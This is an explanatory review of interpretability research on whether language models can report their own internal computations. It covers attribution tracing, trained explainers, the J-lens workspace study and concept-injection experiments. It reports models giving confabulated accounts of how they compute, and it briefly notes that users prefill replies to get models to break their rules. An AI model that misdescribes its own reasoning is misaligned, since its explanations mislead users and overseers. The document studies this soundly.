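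The researchers had traced which features contributed to the answer. A feature is a pattern in a network's activity that tends to appear with a recognizable concept, such as "a number ending in 9". The researchers found two parallel routes, one that estimated the size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit.

| Step | What the model wrote | What the tracing found |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit | 6 + 9 = 15 | A memorized link from "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" to "the sum ends in 5" |
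| Carrying | Carried the 1 | No such step |
| Size | 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | "Near 36" plus "near 60" gives "near 92" |
| Result | 95 | 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5 |

The model's account is partly right, because the model did combine the 6 and the 9, but the rest describes a different method. Lindsey and colleagues also traced the answer in the conversation where they asked for the explanation and found the same features, so the model hadn't switched to the school method there.

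The researchers think the mismatch arises because a model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add through whatever weight changes make its answers more accurate.

### What the tracing can establish

The researchers trace a computation by building a substitute for part of the network. The substitute has 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. They work backwards from the answer, calculate how much each feature contributed to later ones, and keep the largest contributions. The substitute reproduces the original's activations only approximately, and nobody can interpret the remainder. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can't show why information moved from one position to another.

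The result is a hypothesis about the real model, and the researchers test it by changing that model's features. For example, the feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 is also active when the model completes a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of that volume is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998.

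This is good evidence that the memorized link affects what the model writes. The evidence that the model didn't carry a 1 is weaker, because a carrying step could be in the part of the computation that the method misses. But the two routes are enough to produce 95, so it isn't clear what a carrying step would add. The case also can't show how often models misdescribe their arithmetic. The method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and they chose their published examples from the successes.

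Tracing can also test a model's report that it doesn't know something. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model wrote that it could not find a definitive record of a sports figure with that name. The tracing suggests that features for declining to answer are active by default, and that features for familiar names, such as Michael Jordan, suppress them. When the researchers strengthened the features for familiar names, the model named a sport for Batkin.

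The model was right that it didn't know Batkin's sport, but "could not find a record" suggests that it searched for one, and the mechanism looks more like a failure to recognize a name. This explanation is also incomplete, because changes to the model's internal activity had to be very strong to have interesting effects, and activating the features for unknown names wasn't enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan.

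### Training models to describe their activations

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* tested models on thousands of questions about a target model's internal activity. The researchers first obtained the answers using interpretability methods. They then fine-tuned several models, including a copy of the target, to give those answers, and tested the models on new questions.

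In one task, the researchers ran a model on "Paris is the capital of", but replaced some of its activations with ones from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether the model's next word would change, and to what. In another task, it had to predict whether removing a hint from a multiple-choice question would change the model's answer, and to what. The table shows how often each explainer got the whole prediction right when the model being explained was Qwen3-8B.

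| Explainer | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The untrained model scored low on hints mainly because it predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, although about half the hints caused one.

In a third task, the explainer had to describe the kind of text that a particular direction in Llama-3.1-8B's activations responds to. If a direction responds to Tokyo, New York and Paris, the right answer is "city names". The researchers inserted the direction into the explainer's input in place of a word. They scored descriptions of new features by their similarity to reference labels. Whole activations have no reference labels, so the researchers scored those descriptions by how well they predicted where the pattern would appear in text.

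| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | New features (out of 100) | Whole activations (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The model explained itself better than Qwen or the much larger Llama explained it, so general ability can't account for its advantage. But Llama-3-8B, a close relative, explained it just as well. The researchers conclude that an explainer does better the more its activations resemble the target's. The larger Llama needed a conversion step because its activations are longer lists of numbers. When that step started out fitted to align the two models' activations, the larger Llama's score on whole activations rose from 12.6 to 33.8.

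This advantage therefore comes from familiarity with a format, which a model shares with its near-copies, rather than from access that only the model has. The other two tasks included no comparison with a closely related model, so the same explanation could apply to them.

The task also differs from introspection. Training has changed the copy's weights, so it describes the original model rather than itself. The copy is also given the activation as input, whereas a loan model asked about a refusal would have to use whatever remained from its own processing.

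### Asking whether anything has changed

Ferrara's masked introspection test doesn't depend on interpreting the network correctly, because the researcher alters the computation and so knows what changed. Eight open models failed the test.

Each trial starts with an ordinary benchmark question. The software runs the model normally, then runs it again with one alteration, such as a change to the activations at one layer or to one attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in the text). It then asks the model whether anything changed, how sure it is, where the change was and what kind of thing changed. The software asks some models these questions before they have written anything, so they can't use their own text as a clue.

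Three controls guard against false signs of introspection:

- **Sham runs** ask the same questions when nothing has changed, so a model that always claims to notice something gets no credit.
- **Random alterations** that disrupt the output by a similar amount show whether the model is detecting only general damage.
- **A text-only observer** sees the visible output and shows how much an outsider could infer from it.

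Over 11,216 pairs of altered and sham runs, the models' reports had an AUROC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is guessing. A statistical test ruled out an advantage over guessing of more than 0.15 percentage points. Ferrara properly matched the random alterations for only one model, but this matters little here because that control checks whether a success has some other explanation, and the models did not succeed.

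The models' activations did contain information about whether a run had been altered. Probes distinguished altered runs from sham runs with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another. A model fine-tuned for the task correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs in its test, so the questions and scoring could detect the ability when a model had it.

Some of the failure may come from how the models answer yes-or-no questions. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer every time, which produces an AUROC of exactly 0.5 regardless of what the model could detect. But it was less confident in that answer after an alteration, and its confidence distinguished altered runs from sham runs with an AUROC of 0.647, so some information about the change affected its output without changing the answer.

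### Predicting labels computed from activations

A model can also seem to know about its activations when it is only responding to the text. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) had models predict labels that the researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues repeated this test with new controls.

The test uses short descriptions of actions, such as telling a crying baby that you love her or that you hate her. The researchers train a probe to separate acceptable actions from unacceptable ones, then label each description by whether its probe score is high or low. They show the model some of the labeled descriptions and ask it to label new ones. Llama-3.1-8B did this much better than it could have by always choosing the most common label.

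But the labels mostly match whether the action is wrong, which anyone can judge from the sentence. To remove this clue, Singh and colleagues shuffled the labels for right and wrong before training the probe. Each sentence still had a definite score based on the model's activations, but the score no longer corresponded to anything obvious in the sentence. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the most common label.

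Ji-An and colleagues had also computed labels without a probe, using the direction along which the activations varied most. Singh and colleagues used simple classifiers to predict these labels from only the lists of numbers that represent the words before the network's first layer processes them. The classifiers did at least as well as the model.

The same control worked on a test by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026). In that test, a prompt contradicts something the model knows, for example by giving evidence that the capital of France is Rome. The researchers measure how strongly the model's activations favour Paris and Rome, sort each measurement into one of three levels, and ask the model to predict the level. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on only two names from the prompt, such as "France" and "Rome".

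| Model | Level to predict | Model's accuracy | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Strength of the known answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B | Strength of the false answer | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Strength of the known answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Strength of the false answer | 42% | 50% |

The classifiers learned from up to 450 examples and the models from only 30, so this isn't a fair comparison of their abilities. Still, if two names are enough to predict the level, a correct prediction can't establish that a model consulted its activations.

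The test with shuffled labels, by contrast, is harsh because the model must report where its internal activity falls along an arbitrary direction, which it may never use for anything. A person who couldn't report the activity of a random group of brain cells might still know their own reasons, so failure on this test leaves open whether models can report activity that matters to their answers.

### Which contents a model can put into words

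In July 2026, Anthropic researchers looked for internal contents that models can report. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did this mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures which words a pattern of activations makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later:

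Jₙ = average of ∂f / ∂hₙ

word scores = W · Jₙ · hₙ

Here hₙ is the list of activations after layer n, and f is the list after the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The derivative ∂f / ∂hₙ is how much f changes when hₙ changes slightly. W is the network's usual final step, which turns f into a score for every token. (The full version also rescales the list before this step.)

The average covers 1,000 prompts, so if a small push in some direction made the model write "soccer" in one prompt but had no effect in the other 999, the average would be close to zero. The lens therefore picks out directions that generally make the model more likely to write a word, even when it isn't about to write it. Only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at any moment. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the set of patterns that such small combinations can form.

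In one experiment, researchers told the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, a lens applied to its internal activity showed "soccer". When the researchers replaced the soccer direction in that activity with the rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby".

The researchers also tested whether activity outside the J-space could drive the model's reports. They split each concept's activation pattern into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 6–7% of the pattern's variation, but swapping it for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the outside part at the same strength did so in 5%.

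The J-space also carries intermediate steps in reasoning. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8, and the lens shows "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer became 6. On 50 questions with a hidden step like this, replacing that step produced the corresponding answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

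### When reports and behaviour use different routes

An experiment on line breaks shows that a model can correctly report a fact from internal activity that it doesn't use to act on that fact. When a passage has lines of similar length, the model continues it with lines of about the same length, so it must keep track of the number of characters. The lens showed no numbers while the model was doing this. When Gurnee and colleagues asked how long a line was, the lens showed numbers, and the model answered 46.

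They then replaced every number in the forties with one in the sixties. The model now reported 65 characters, but it still broke its lines in the same place. Results were similar across 11 passages. In another experiment, replacing "Spanish" with "French" made the model call a Spanish passage French, though it still continued the passage in Spanish.

A loan model could also use the applicant's income through one internal pathway to make the decision and through a different one to explain it.

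This may explain the addition case. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues compare that case to people inventing explanations for mental processes they can't observe, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses that Anthropic invited. They note that the similarity isn't yet well documented. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49. A model might therefore be able to report its intermediate results correctly and still misdescribe how it added 4 and 17.

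Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, makes a related distinction in the same set of commentaries. He says the lens shows the quantities a model stores, but we shouldn't expect it to show much about how the model computes them.

### Objections to the workspace study

The J-lens selects directions by their effect on words, so they unsurprisingly affect what a model says, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. The results on reasoning are less predictable, because the J-lens's definition doesn't require the model to use "spider" to work out the number of legs.

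Much of the criticism is about the comparison with global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. According to AXR Lab's *Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory*, Erik Hoel objects that the study drops most of the theory's requirements and keeps those that naturally go with being reportable. Patrick Butlin and three other researchers accept in their commentary that some contents are available for both reasoning and report, but they think separate mechanisms, rather than one unified system, may make them available. If so, the study could still be right about which contents a model can report, which is what matters for checking explanations.

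The lens also has practical limits. It finds only concepts that match a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It shows which concepts are present but not how they relate, and some of its readings make no sense to the researchers. When the researchers swapped one concept for another in 16 kinds of question, such as replacing France with China in questions about capitals and languages, only 76 of 192 swaps produced the corresponding answer. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101.

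Nanda's team repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. Swaps had a weak effect on what the model reported. The team reproduced the results on language, but not those on poetry or arithmetic. On questions with a hidden step, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the step, so those results don't show that the model used the step. Nanda still finds the main claim convincing and suggests that the team's own errors, a weaker model and easy questions may explain the failures.

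### A model's report and a translation of its activity

The lens is a separate tool that researchers use to translate the model's activity, so when it shows "spider", the model itself has not reported that it is thinking of a spider. Other tools produce whole sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced one that learns to describe activations in words from which the activations can be reconstructed.

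| Method | What produces the words | A typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-report | The model, answering a question | It may give the explanation a person would give |
| Trained explainer | A fine-tuned copy or another model, reading an activation | It learns any errors in its training labels |
| J-lens | A fixed calculation on the activations | It can name only single tokens |
| Natural-language autoencoder | A system trained to put activations into words | It may invent details |

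A good translation of a model's internal activity is not evidence that the model can report the same thing. Ferrara's probes detected changes that the models' own answers didn't reflect. In an online comment on the workspace study, Viswanath describes a similar mismatch in Llama-70B. Concepts added outside the J-space affected the model and could be read with a natural-language autoencoder, but the model denied that anything was there.

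Translations can be useful when a model's own account is unreliable, but they need testing too. Gurnee and colleagues warn that tools that write free text may confabulate. In experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, such tools didn't help observers predict the effects of editing a prompt.

### When the measurement may be wrong

If a model's report disagrees with a reading of its activations, the reading could be wrong. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* used an automated method to produce its reference labels for features. In a test of how well descriptions predicted where features would be active, these labels scored 43.3 out of 100 and the trained model's own descriptions scored 45.1. A description marked wrong for differing from its label may therefore have been more accurate than the label.

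Agreement between two tools is reassuring only if they don't make the same errors. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the J-lens helped an AI agent investigate odd behaviour, using cases that natural-language autoencoders had supposedly explained. Nanda considers the explanations plausible but doesn't trust the autoencoders enough to be confident in them. Nanda also expects the two tools' readings to be correlated, because both rely on how the model represents words.

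Changing the activations and observing the answer is a stronger check, because a description that predicts the effect of a change has passed a test it could have failed. But a strong intervention can push the network into a state it would never reach by itself, and an explanation of its behavior in that state may not explain its original answer.

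## Injecting a known concept into a model's activations

In concept injection, which Lindsey introduced in 2025, researchers add the pattern of activity for a chosen concept, such as bread, to a network and see whether the model notices it. They don't have to interpret the pattern because they put it there themselves. Ferrara's test also altered models' computation, but an injected pattern has a meaning that the model can try to name.

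### Making and adding a concept vector

To find the pattern for bread, Lindsey gave a model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded the activations of one layer at the last token before the reply. These activations contain information about bread, but also information that any such request would produce, such as that a user has asked for something and a reply comes next. Lindsey removed most of this shared part by recording the activations for 100 other words, including desks, honey and justice, and subtracting their average:

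v = h(bread) − average of h(other words)

The result, v, is called a concept vector. To inject it, the software adds it to the activations of the same layer while the model processes a different text:

h′ = h + αv

where h is the original list of activations and α is the strength of the injection. Lindsey tried strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8. With only three numbers, the calculation would look like this:

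| | First number | Second number | Third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations for "Tell me about bread" | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| Average for the other words | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Concept vector for bread | 0 | −2 | 6 |
| Amount added at strength 2 | 0 | −4 | 12 |

The first number is the same for bread as for the average word, so subtracting the average removes it. But Lindsey recorded the vector when the model was about to talk about bread, so it may contain a tendency to talk about bread as well as the idea of bread.

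Lindsey made vectors for 50 words in this way, including dust, poetry and secrecy. A few early examples used pairs of texts instead. For one, Lindsey subtracted the activations for ordinary text from those for text in capital letters to get a vector for "all caps". When Lindsey injected this vector into Claude Opus 4.1, the model reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting.

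### Why the model must notice before it names the concept

In the main experiment, the prompt tells the model that the user is a researcher who can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so in half of the trials. It then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. The injection starts just before this question and continues until the end of the reply.

Naming the concept is weak evidence of introspection, because a model with the bread vector in its activations tends to talk about bread anyway. It could then infer from its own out-of-place words that someone had injected a thought about bread. In one trial, Opus 4.1 first denied detecting anything, then compared its mental state to "my typical amphitheaters". It then remarked that this was odd and correctly named amphitheaters as the injected thought, which anyone reading the reply could also have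 inferred.

Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before it mentioned the concept, or in the same phrase. If a reply begins "Yes, I detect an injected thought", nothing in the preceding text indicates an injection, so the information must have come from the activations. The model also had to name the right concept, or something closely related, in a coherent reply. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies, with instructions to reject those in which the tested model seemed, for example, to be perceiving real dust rather than having a thought about dust.

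### How often Claude models noticed

Lindsey tested nine Claude models, with 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and injection strength. Opus 4.1 did best at a strength of 2 and a layer about two thirds of the way through the network, where it succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models (the versions Anthropic released to customers) claimed to detect one.

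Twenty per cent of 50 trials is only ten successes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 33%. Picking the best layer and strength after trying them all also tends to inflate the score slightly. But a model with no false alarms in 100 trials probably has a false alarm rate below about 3%, so the difference between its success rate and its false alarm rate is too large to be explained by chance.

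Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the two most capable models in the study, did about equally well. Among the others, success didn't depend much on capability. Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’* quotes Lindsey as saying "there's not a clear trend line".

Post-training seems to matter more. Lindsey also tested pretrained models without any post-training. The score was

net score = rate of correct identifications − rate of false alarms

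and no pretrained model scored above zero. Most of them often claimed to detect injected thoughts when there were none. This score is hard on models that say yes too easily. Suppose a model says yes in 40% of trials, with or without an injection, and names the right concept in half of the injection trials where it says yes. It would score 20 − 40 = −20 points, even though it named many concepts correctly. So the result shows that pretrained models can't reliably tell injection trials from ordinary ones, but they might still contain some of the machinery for doing so.

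Different kinds of post-training also gave different results. Anthropic had trained unreleased versions of the same models to avoid refusing requests. Some of these versions gave many false alarms, in which Opus 4's version most often claimed to notice apples or elephants. But the versions of three older models, Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3, detected real injections significantly more often than they gave false alarms. Some of the older production models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, so their low scores may partly reflect how Anthropic had trained them to talk about themselves.

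Opus 4.1 was best at noticing abstract nouns, such as justice and betrayal, but it also had some success with famous people, countries, concrete nouns and verbs.

### What happens when the injection is too weak or too strong

At low injection strengths, Opus 4.1 usually said it detected nothing. Some injections may have been too weak to notice, but the model also missed some concepts at strengths where it detected others.

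Sometimes the model denied detecting anything while the concept was clearly affecting its words. After an injection of the ocean vector, it wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Similarly, students in Nisbett and Wilson's word-pair experiment named Tide without realizing that the word pairs had influenced them.

At high strengths, the injected concept dominated the model's responses. With a strong injection of dust, the output described seeing a faint speck of it. With vegetables, the output included "fruits and vegetables are good for me". Even stronger injections produced garbled text. Strengths of 2 and 4 worked best, but the best strength varied by concept.

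### Checking for simpler explanations

Lindsey tested several ways in which Opus 4.1 might have succeeded without noticing anything about its own state.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Injections make the model say yes to any question | Ask 20 unrelated questions to which the right answer is no | No increase in yes answers |
| The model says yes because that lets it talk about the concept | Invite it to talk about a concept of its choice if it detects nothing | It still detected injections in 18% of 50 trials |
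| The model notices any disturbance of the same size | Add random vectors instead of concepts | It noticed 9 of 100, and only when the vectors were much larger |

Half of the unrelated questions were about facts, such as whether penguins live at the North Pole, and half were about the model, such as whether it gets tired. Most of these questions have a firm answer, though, and a slight push towards yes might have more effect on a question the model is unsure about. Singh and colleagues raise a different objection, that models may be detecting any anomaly rather than interference with their activations.

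The second test is more convincing. A model injected with the bread vector might say yes because that answer leads naturally to describing the injected thought, which gives it a chance to mention bread. The new prompt also let it mention bread after saying no, yet the success rate hardly changed, since the difference between 18% and 20% is a single trial.

The random vectors had to be as large as a concept vector at strength 8 before the model detected any of them, so size alone doesn't explain why it detected concepts at strength 2. Lindsey also tried injecting the negative of each concept vector. At strength 4 this worked about as well as injecting the concept itself, which is surprising because the negative of "bread" has no obvious meaning. The model claimed to detect thoughts about things like mirrors, water and Pennsylvania, and Lindsey could find no pattern in them. Lindsey suspects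 that the model made up these words, but thinks it may have detected that something was there. A model might therefore detect an injection without being able to identify it.

The wording of the prompt had a large effect. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment, injections raised the rate of yes answers from 20% to 42%. But only 2 of the 50 replies suggested awareness of the concept, including one that described "architectural spaces" after an injection of amphitheaters. The model may have given the other extra yes answers because it vaguely sensed that something was wrong, or because the injection made it more willing to agree with a question it was unsure about.

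Lindsey also asked models what they were thinking about. Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 named the injected concept significantly more often than the other models. This is weaker evidence, because a tendency to say the word would be enough to produce the answer, as in Lindsey's example about love.

### Telling an injected thought from a text

Because concept vectors come from a model's activations while it reads a word, injecting one might make the model treat that word as part of the text. Lindsey's second experiment tested this by injecting a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly." In separate prompts, Lindsey asked the model what word it thought about while reading the sentence and asked it to repeat the sentence.

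For the first question, Claude Sonnet 4 compared the model's answer with ten words, one of which was the injected concept, and picked the closest. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. The second answer counted only if it contained the whole sentence. Across 50 pairs of sentences and concepts, every model got both answers right much more often than expected by chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. The best layer for Opus 4.1 was the same as in the first experiment.

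The model gave either the injected concept or the text depending on the question, so the injection hadn't replaced the text. Lindsey doesn't find this particularly surprising, because earlier research had shown that a network's middle and late layers hold more abstract information than the words themselves. Different attention heads could retrieve the two kinds of information. The model also doesn't have to notice anything unusual to answer the first question, since it only has to give a word and the injection supplies one. The result again depended on the prompt's wording, as the Opus models did much worse in informal tests when the instruction "Answer immediately" was removed.

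### Disowning words that someone else wrote

The third experiment looked for introspection that a model might use without being asked. Users can sometimes write the beginning of a model's reply, which is called prefilling. Some do this to get a model to break its rules, so a model benefits from recognizing words it wouldn't have chosen.

Lindsey asked models what word came to mind when they read a sentence, but filled in a random answer for them, such as "bread" for a sentence about a crooked painting. When Lindsey then asked whether they had meant to say that word, the models usually said it was an accident.

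A model could work this out from the text, since bread has nothing to do with a crooked painting. It could also check its activations from before the answer, which contain something like a prediction of what it was about to say. To tell which it was doing, Lindsey injected the concept of bread into the activations for the sentence about the painting. The text stayed the same, so a model that relied on the text alone should still have called the word unintended. Instead, Opus 4.1 often accepted it as intentional.

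Lindsey measured how often models called the word an accident, over 50 pairs of sentences and words, and ran three checks:

- Injecting an unrelated concept, to see whether any injection would have the same effect.
- Injecting the matching concept only after the filled-in word, when it could no longer look like an earlier intention. This did not have a similar effect.
- Asking the model to repeat the sentence, to make sure that the injection hadn't garbled its reading of the text.

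Injecting the concept reduced how often models disowned words by more than the controls did. The effect was largest in Opus 4 and 4.1, and many other models showed a smaller one. In Opus 4.1 it was strongest when the injection was a little over halfway through the network. Injecting at the layer that had worked best in the first two experiments had no effect, so Lindsey concludes that models don't have a single mechanism for introspection.

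These checks make it likely that the model consults its earlier activations, but they don't show that it checks them for an intention. The injection may have made bread seem relevant to the sentence, and the model may have treated a relevant word as probably its own. Lindsey allows for possibilities between recalculating from the text and consulting a stored prediction.

When the model accepted the word, it also invented a reason why the word had come to mind. One reason was plausible and the model stuck to it, but another was so strange that the model took it back. Participants in Johansson and colleagues' photograph experiment similarly explained choices they had never made. A model's judgement about whether it meant to say something can thus depend on its internal state even when its explanation of why is a confabulation.

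### Thinking about aquariums on request

In the fourth experiment, Lindsey told models to copy out a sentence and think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", while they did so. Other prompts told them not to think about the word. Lindsey then compared the activations during the copying with the concept vector for aquariums, using a measure called cosine similarity:

similarity = (h · v) / (‖h‖ × ‖v‖)

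This is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they point in opposite directions, regardless of their size.

Every model represented the concept more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Even when told not to, most models still represented it more strongly than unrelated concepts, so just mentioning aquariums has some effect, as it does on people.

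Promises had about as much effect as instructions. The concept was stronger when the prompt promised a reward for thinking about aquariums than when it threatened a punishment. Lindsey got similar results with prompts that offered to donate to charity or to terrorist organizations. Positive and negative sentences that didn't tell the model to do anything, such as "There is such thing as aquariums" and its opposite, made much less difference or none. The models were therefore responding to more than whether the words around "aquariums" were positive or negative.

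In Opus 4.1, the concept's representation had faded by the last layer to the level of unrelated words, too weak to influence the text. In the older Claude 3 models, it was still present in that layer, as if they were close to producing the word. Lindsey suggests a simple explanation, that more capable models predict the next word in the sentence with more confidence, and this prediction outweighs everything else.

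Controlling a thought doesn't require being aware of it, and Lindsey says this experiment may not involve introspection at all. The same mechanisms that prepare a model to write about aquariums could produce the result. Models may also have this control only when the prompt names the concept. When Aoki and colleagues gave models only a score based on their activations, they found only small and inconsistent effects. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that Claude can, when asked, adjust the contents of its J-space, the patterns that Gurnee and colleagues linked to words.

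### The limits of the experiments

Models never encounter concept injection in training or ordinary use, so these results may not apply to thoughts that arise in normal conversation. The unfamiliarity of the task could make the models look worse than they are. Lindsey told VentureBeat that the experiments were "kind of on hard mode" because the model had to do something unfamiliar within a single forward pass. But an injected thought may also be easier to notice than a natural one, which by definition fits its surroundings. A loan model that could detect an injected thought about postcodes might still fail to detect that the postcode on a form had led it to refuse a loan.

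Most of what the models said about their experiences is impossible to check. After Lindsey injected the concept of constellations, Opus 4.1 wrote that Orion and the Big Dipper had appeared "vividly" and that the thought felt artificially placed. The reply matches the injected concept, but the experiment provides no evidence that anything in the network was vivid or felt artificial. The prompt had already told the model that someone might be placing thoughts in its mind.

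The experiments also provide no direct evidence that models represent a thought as their own, since the processing that leads a model to say yes could be quite simple. Lindsey suggests a mechanism that detects when activations are unusual for the context. A fixed threshold would not be enough, since normal activations depend on the prompt. The mechanism also seems to respond to some concepts more than others. It is unclear why training would produce such a mechanism, so it probably developed for some other purpose.

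Lindsey used only one or a few prompts for each experiment. The models also differed in many ways, so it is hard to say why some did better.

### Tests of other and newer models

Lindsey finished these experiments before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, so even the best-performing models tested are now old. Other researchers have since tried concept injection on open-weight models. In *Latent Introspection*, Kulveit (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model wrote that nothing had happened, but its activations showed clear signs of detection, which weakened in the last layers. Giving the model accurate information about how AI introspection might work raised its sensitivity to injections from 0.3% to 39.9%, with hardly any increase in false alarms.

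In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated the existing experiments on a wide range of models and called the overall results "fairly messy". Injecting a concept requires access to a model's activations, which the leading companies don't give to outsiders. Shiller points out that independent researchers therefore can't directly test the models most likely to have the ability, and argues that the companies' own researchers need to show that their models differ from the public ones.

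## What the detection of injected concepts shows

At the best setting Lindsey found, Claude Opus 4.1 reported and correctly named injected concepts in about 20% of trials, and it never claimed to notice one when nothing had been injected. Researchers disagree about what produced these reports. Only Anthropic can alter Claude's activations, so other groups have tested the possible explanations on open-weight models.

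| What might make a model report an injection | What should happen if this is right |
|---|---|
| The injection makes "yes" a more likely answer to any question | Answers to unrelated questions should shift too |
| The model notices that something is unusual | It should also report an injection when only the prompt is unusual |
| The model notices a disturbance in its activations but can't tell what it is about | It should detect injections and then guess the concept |
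| The model notices the injected concept itself | It should say yes more often when asked about the right concept than about a wrong one |

### Whether the injection just produces a "yes"

In Lindsey's example of a model stimulated to write "love", the report is correct without the model detecting its own state. Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett call this causal bypassing, because the intervention changes the report by a path that avoids the state. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, Morris and Plunkett consider the detection of injected thoughts the best existing test for guarding against it. The vector for bread has no obvious connection to the idea of an injection, so it shouldn't directly cause a model to report one.

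An injection could lead a model to say that it detects an injected concept by making it less sure of its normal answer, which is no. Macar and colleagues describe an experiment by Godet on Mistral-22B, in which injections made the model more likely to answer yes by similar amounts for the detection question and for unrelated questions, such as whether it believes that 1 + 1 = 3. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) likewise traced Llama 3.1 8B's apparent success on yes-or-no questions to a general shift towards yes.

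Lindsey had checked for this and found that injections didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes to unrelated questions. But counting answers can miss a shift, as *Introspection or entropy?*, an online analysis of 14 open models, points out. The analysis instead measures the gap between the scores that a model gives to the tokens YES and NO. If these are the only possible answers, then

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap))

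Suppose an injection halves every gap:

| Question | Gap before | Gap after | P(yes) before | P(yes) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did you detect an injected thought? | −3 | −1.5 | 5% | 18% |
| Is the Earth flat? | −10 | −5 | 0.005% | 0.7% |

The injection had a larger effect on the question about the Earth, but someone counting would notice a change only in the answers to the detection question.

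Across the 14 models, injections moved the gap about as much for factual questions as for the detection question. The average difference was 0.013, indistinguishable from zero. Individual models ranged from 4.14 in favour of the detection question, in a small Qwen model, to 2.83 in favour of the factual questions, in a larger one. The best predictor of a shift was how strongly the model had preferred one answer beforehand. Injections pushed several models towards NO when asked whether the Earth is round, which a simple bias towards YES can't explain.

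The analysis also tested whether the models' answers depended on which concept was injected. The models were asked whether they detected a thought about oceans after an injection of either oceans or a very different concept, such as masquerades. No model leaned significantly more towards yes when the injected concept matched the one in the question.

Lost confidence does not easily explain some other results. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) studied two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Even when these models denied an injection, the odds of "yes" over "no" in their middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times as high as in ordinary trials. But on unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, injections made "yes" less likely relative to "no".

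Loss of confidence can make yes and no equally likely, but it can't by itself make yes more likely than no. Macar and colleagues injected 500 concepts into Gemma 3 27B, and the model reported an injection 66% of the time for the 242 concepts it detected best. Random effects of particular vectors could push the rate for some concepts past 50%, but an average this high suggests that something else also contributes.

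Asking a question without a yes-or-no answer also avoids the problem. A comment on *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* describes injecting a concept into one of five sentences and asking the model which one. A bias towards yes can't improve accuracy on this task, and the commenter reports that accuracy rises with model size. Macar and colleagues say that Godet also found better-than-chance detection with a task that avoided yes-or-no answers. These results rule out the simplest kind of bypass, but the model might still choose the disturbed sentence just because it stands out, much as the position of the stockings influenced shoppers' choices.

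*Introspection or entropy?* acknowledges that its results do not show that open models can't introspect, and that nobody has explained why injections would shrink the gap. Reversing the detection question to ask whether a trial had been free of injections gave inconsistent results. One Qwen model became more likely to say yes after an injection.

### Injected thoughts and strange instructions

A model could correctly detect that something was unusual without detecting a change to its activations. In Lindsey's experiment, only the trials with injections were unusual, so a model that detected anything odd would have done just as well as one that detected the change itself.

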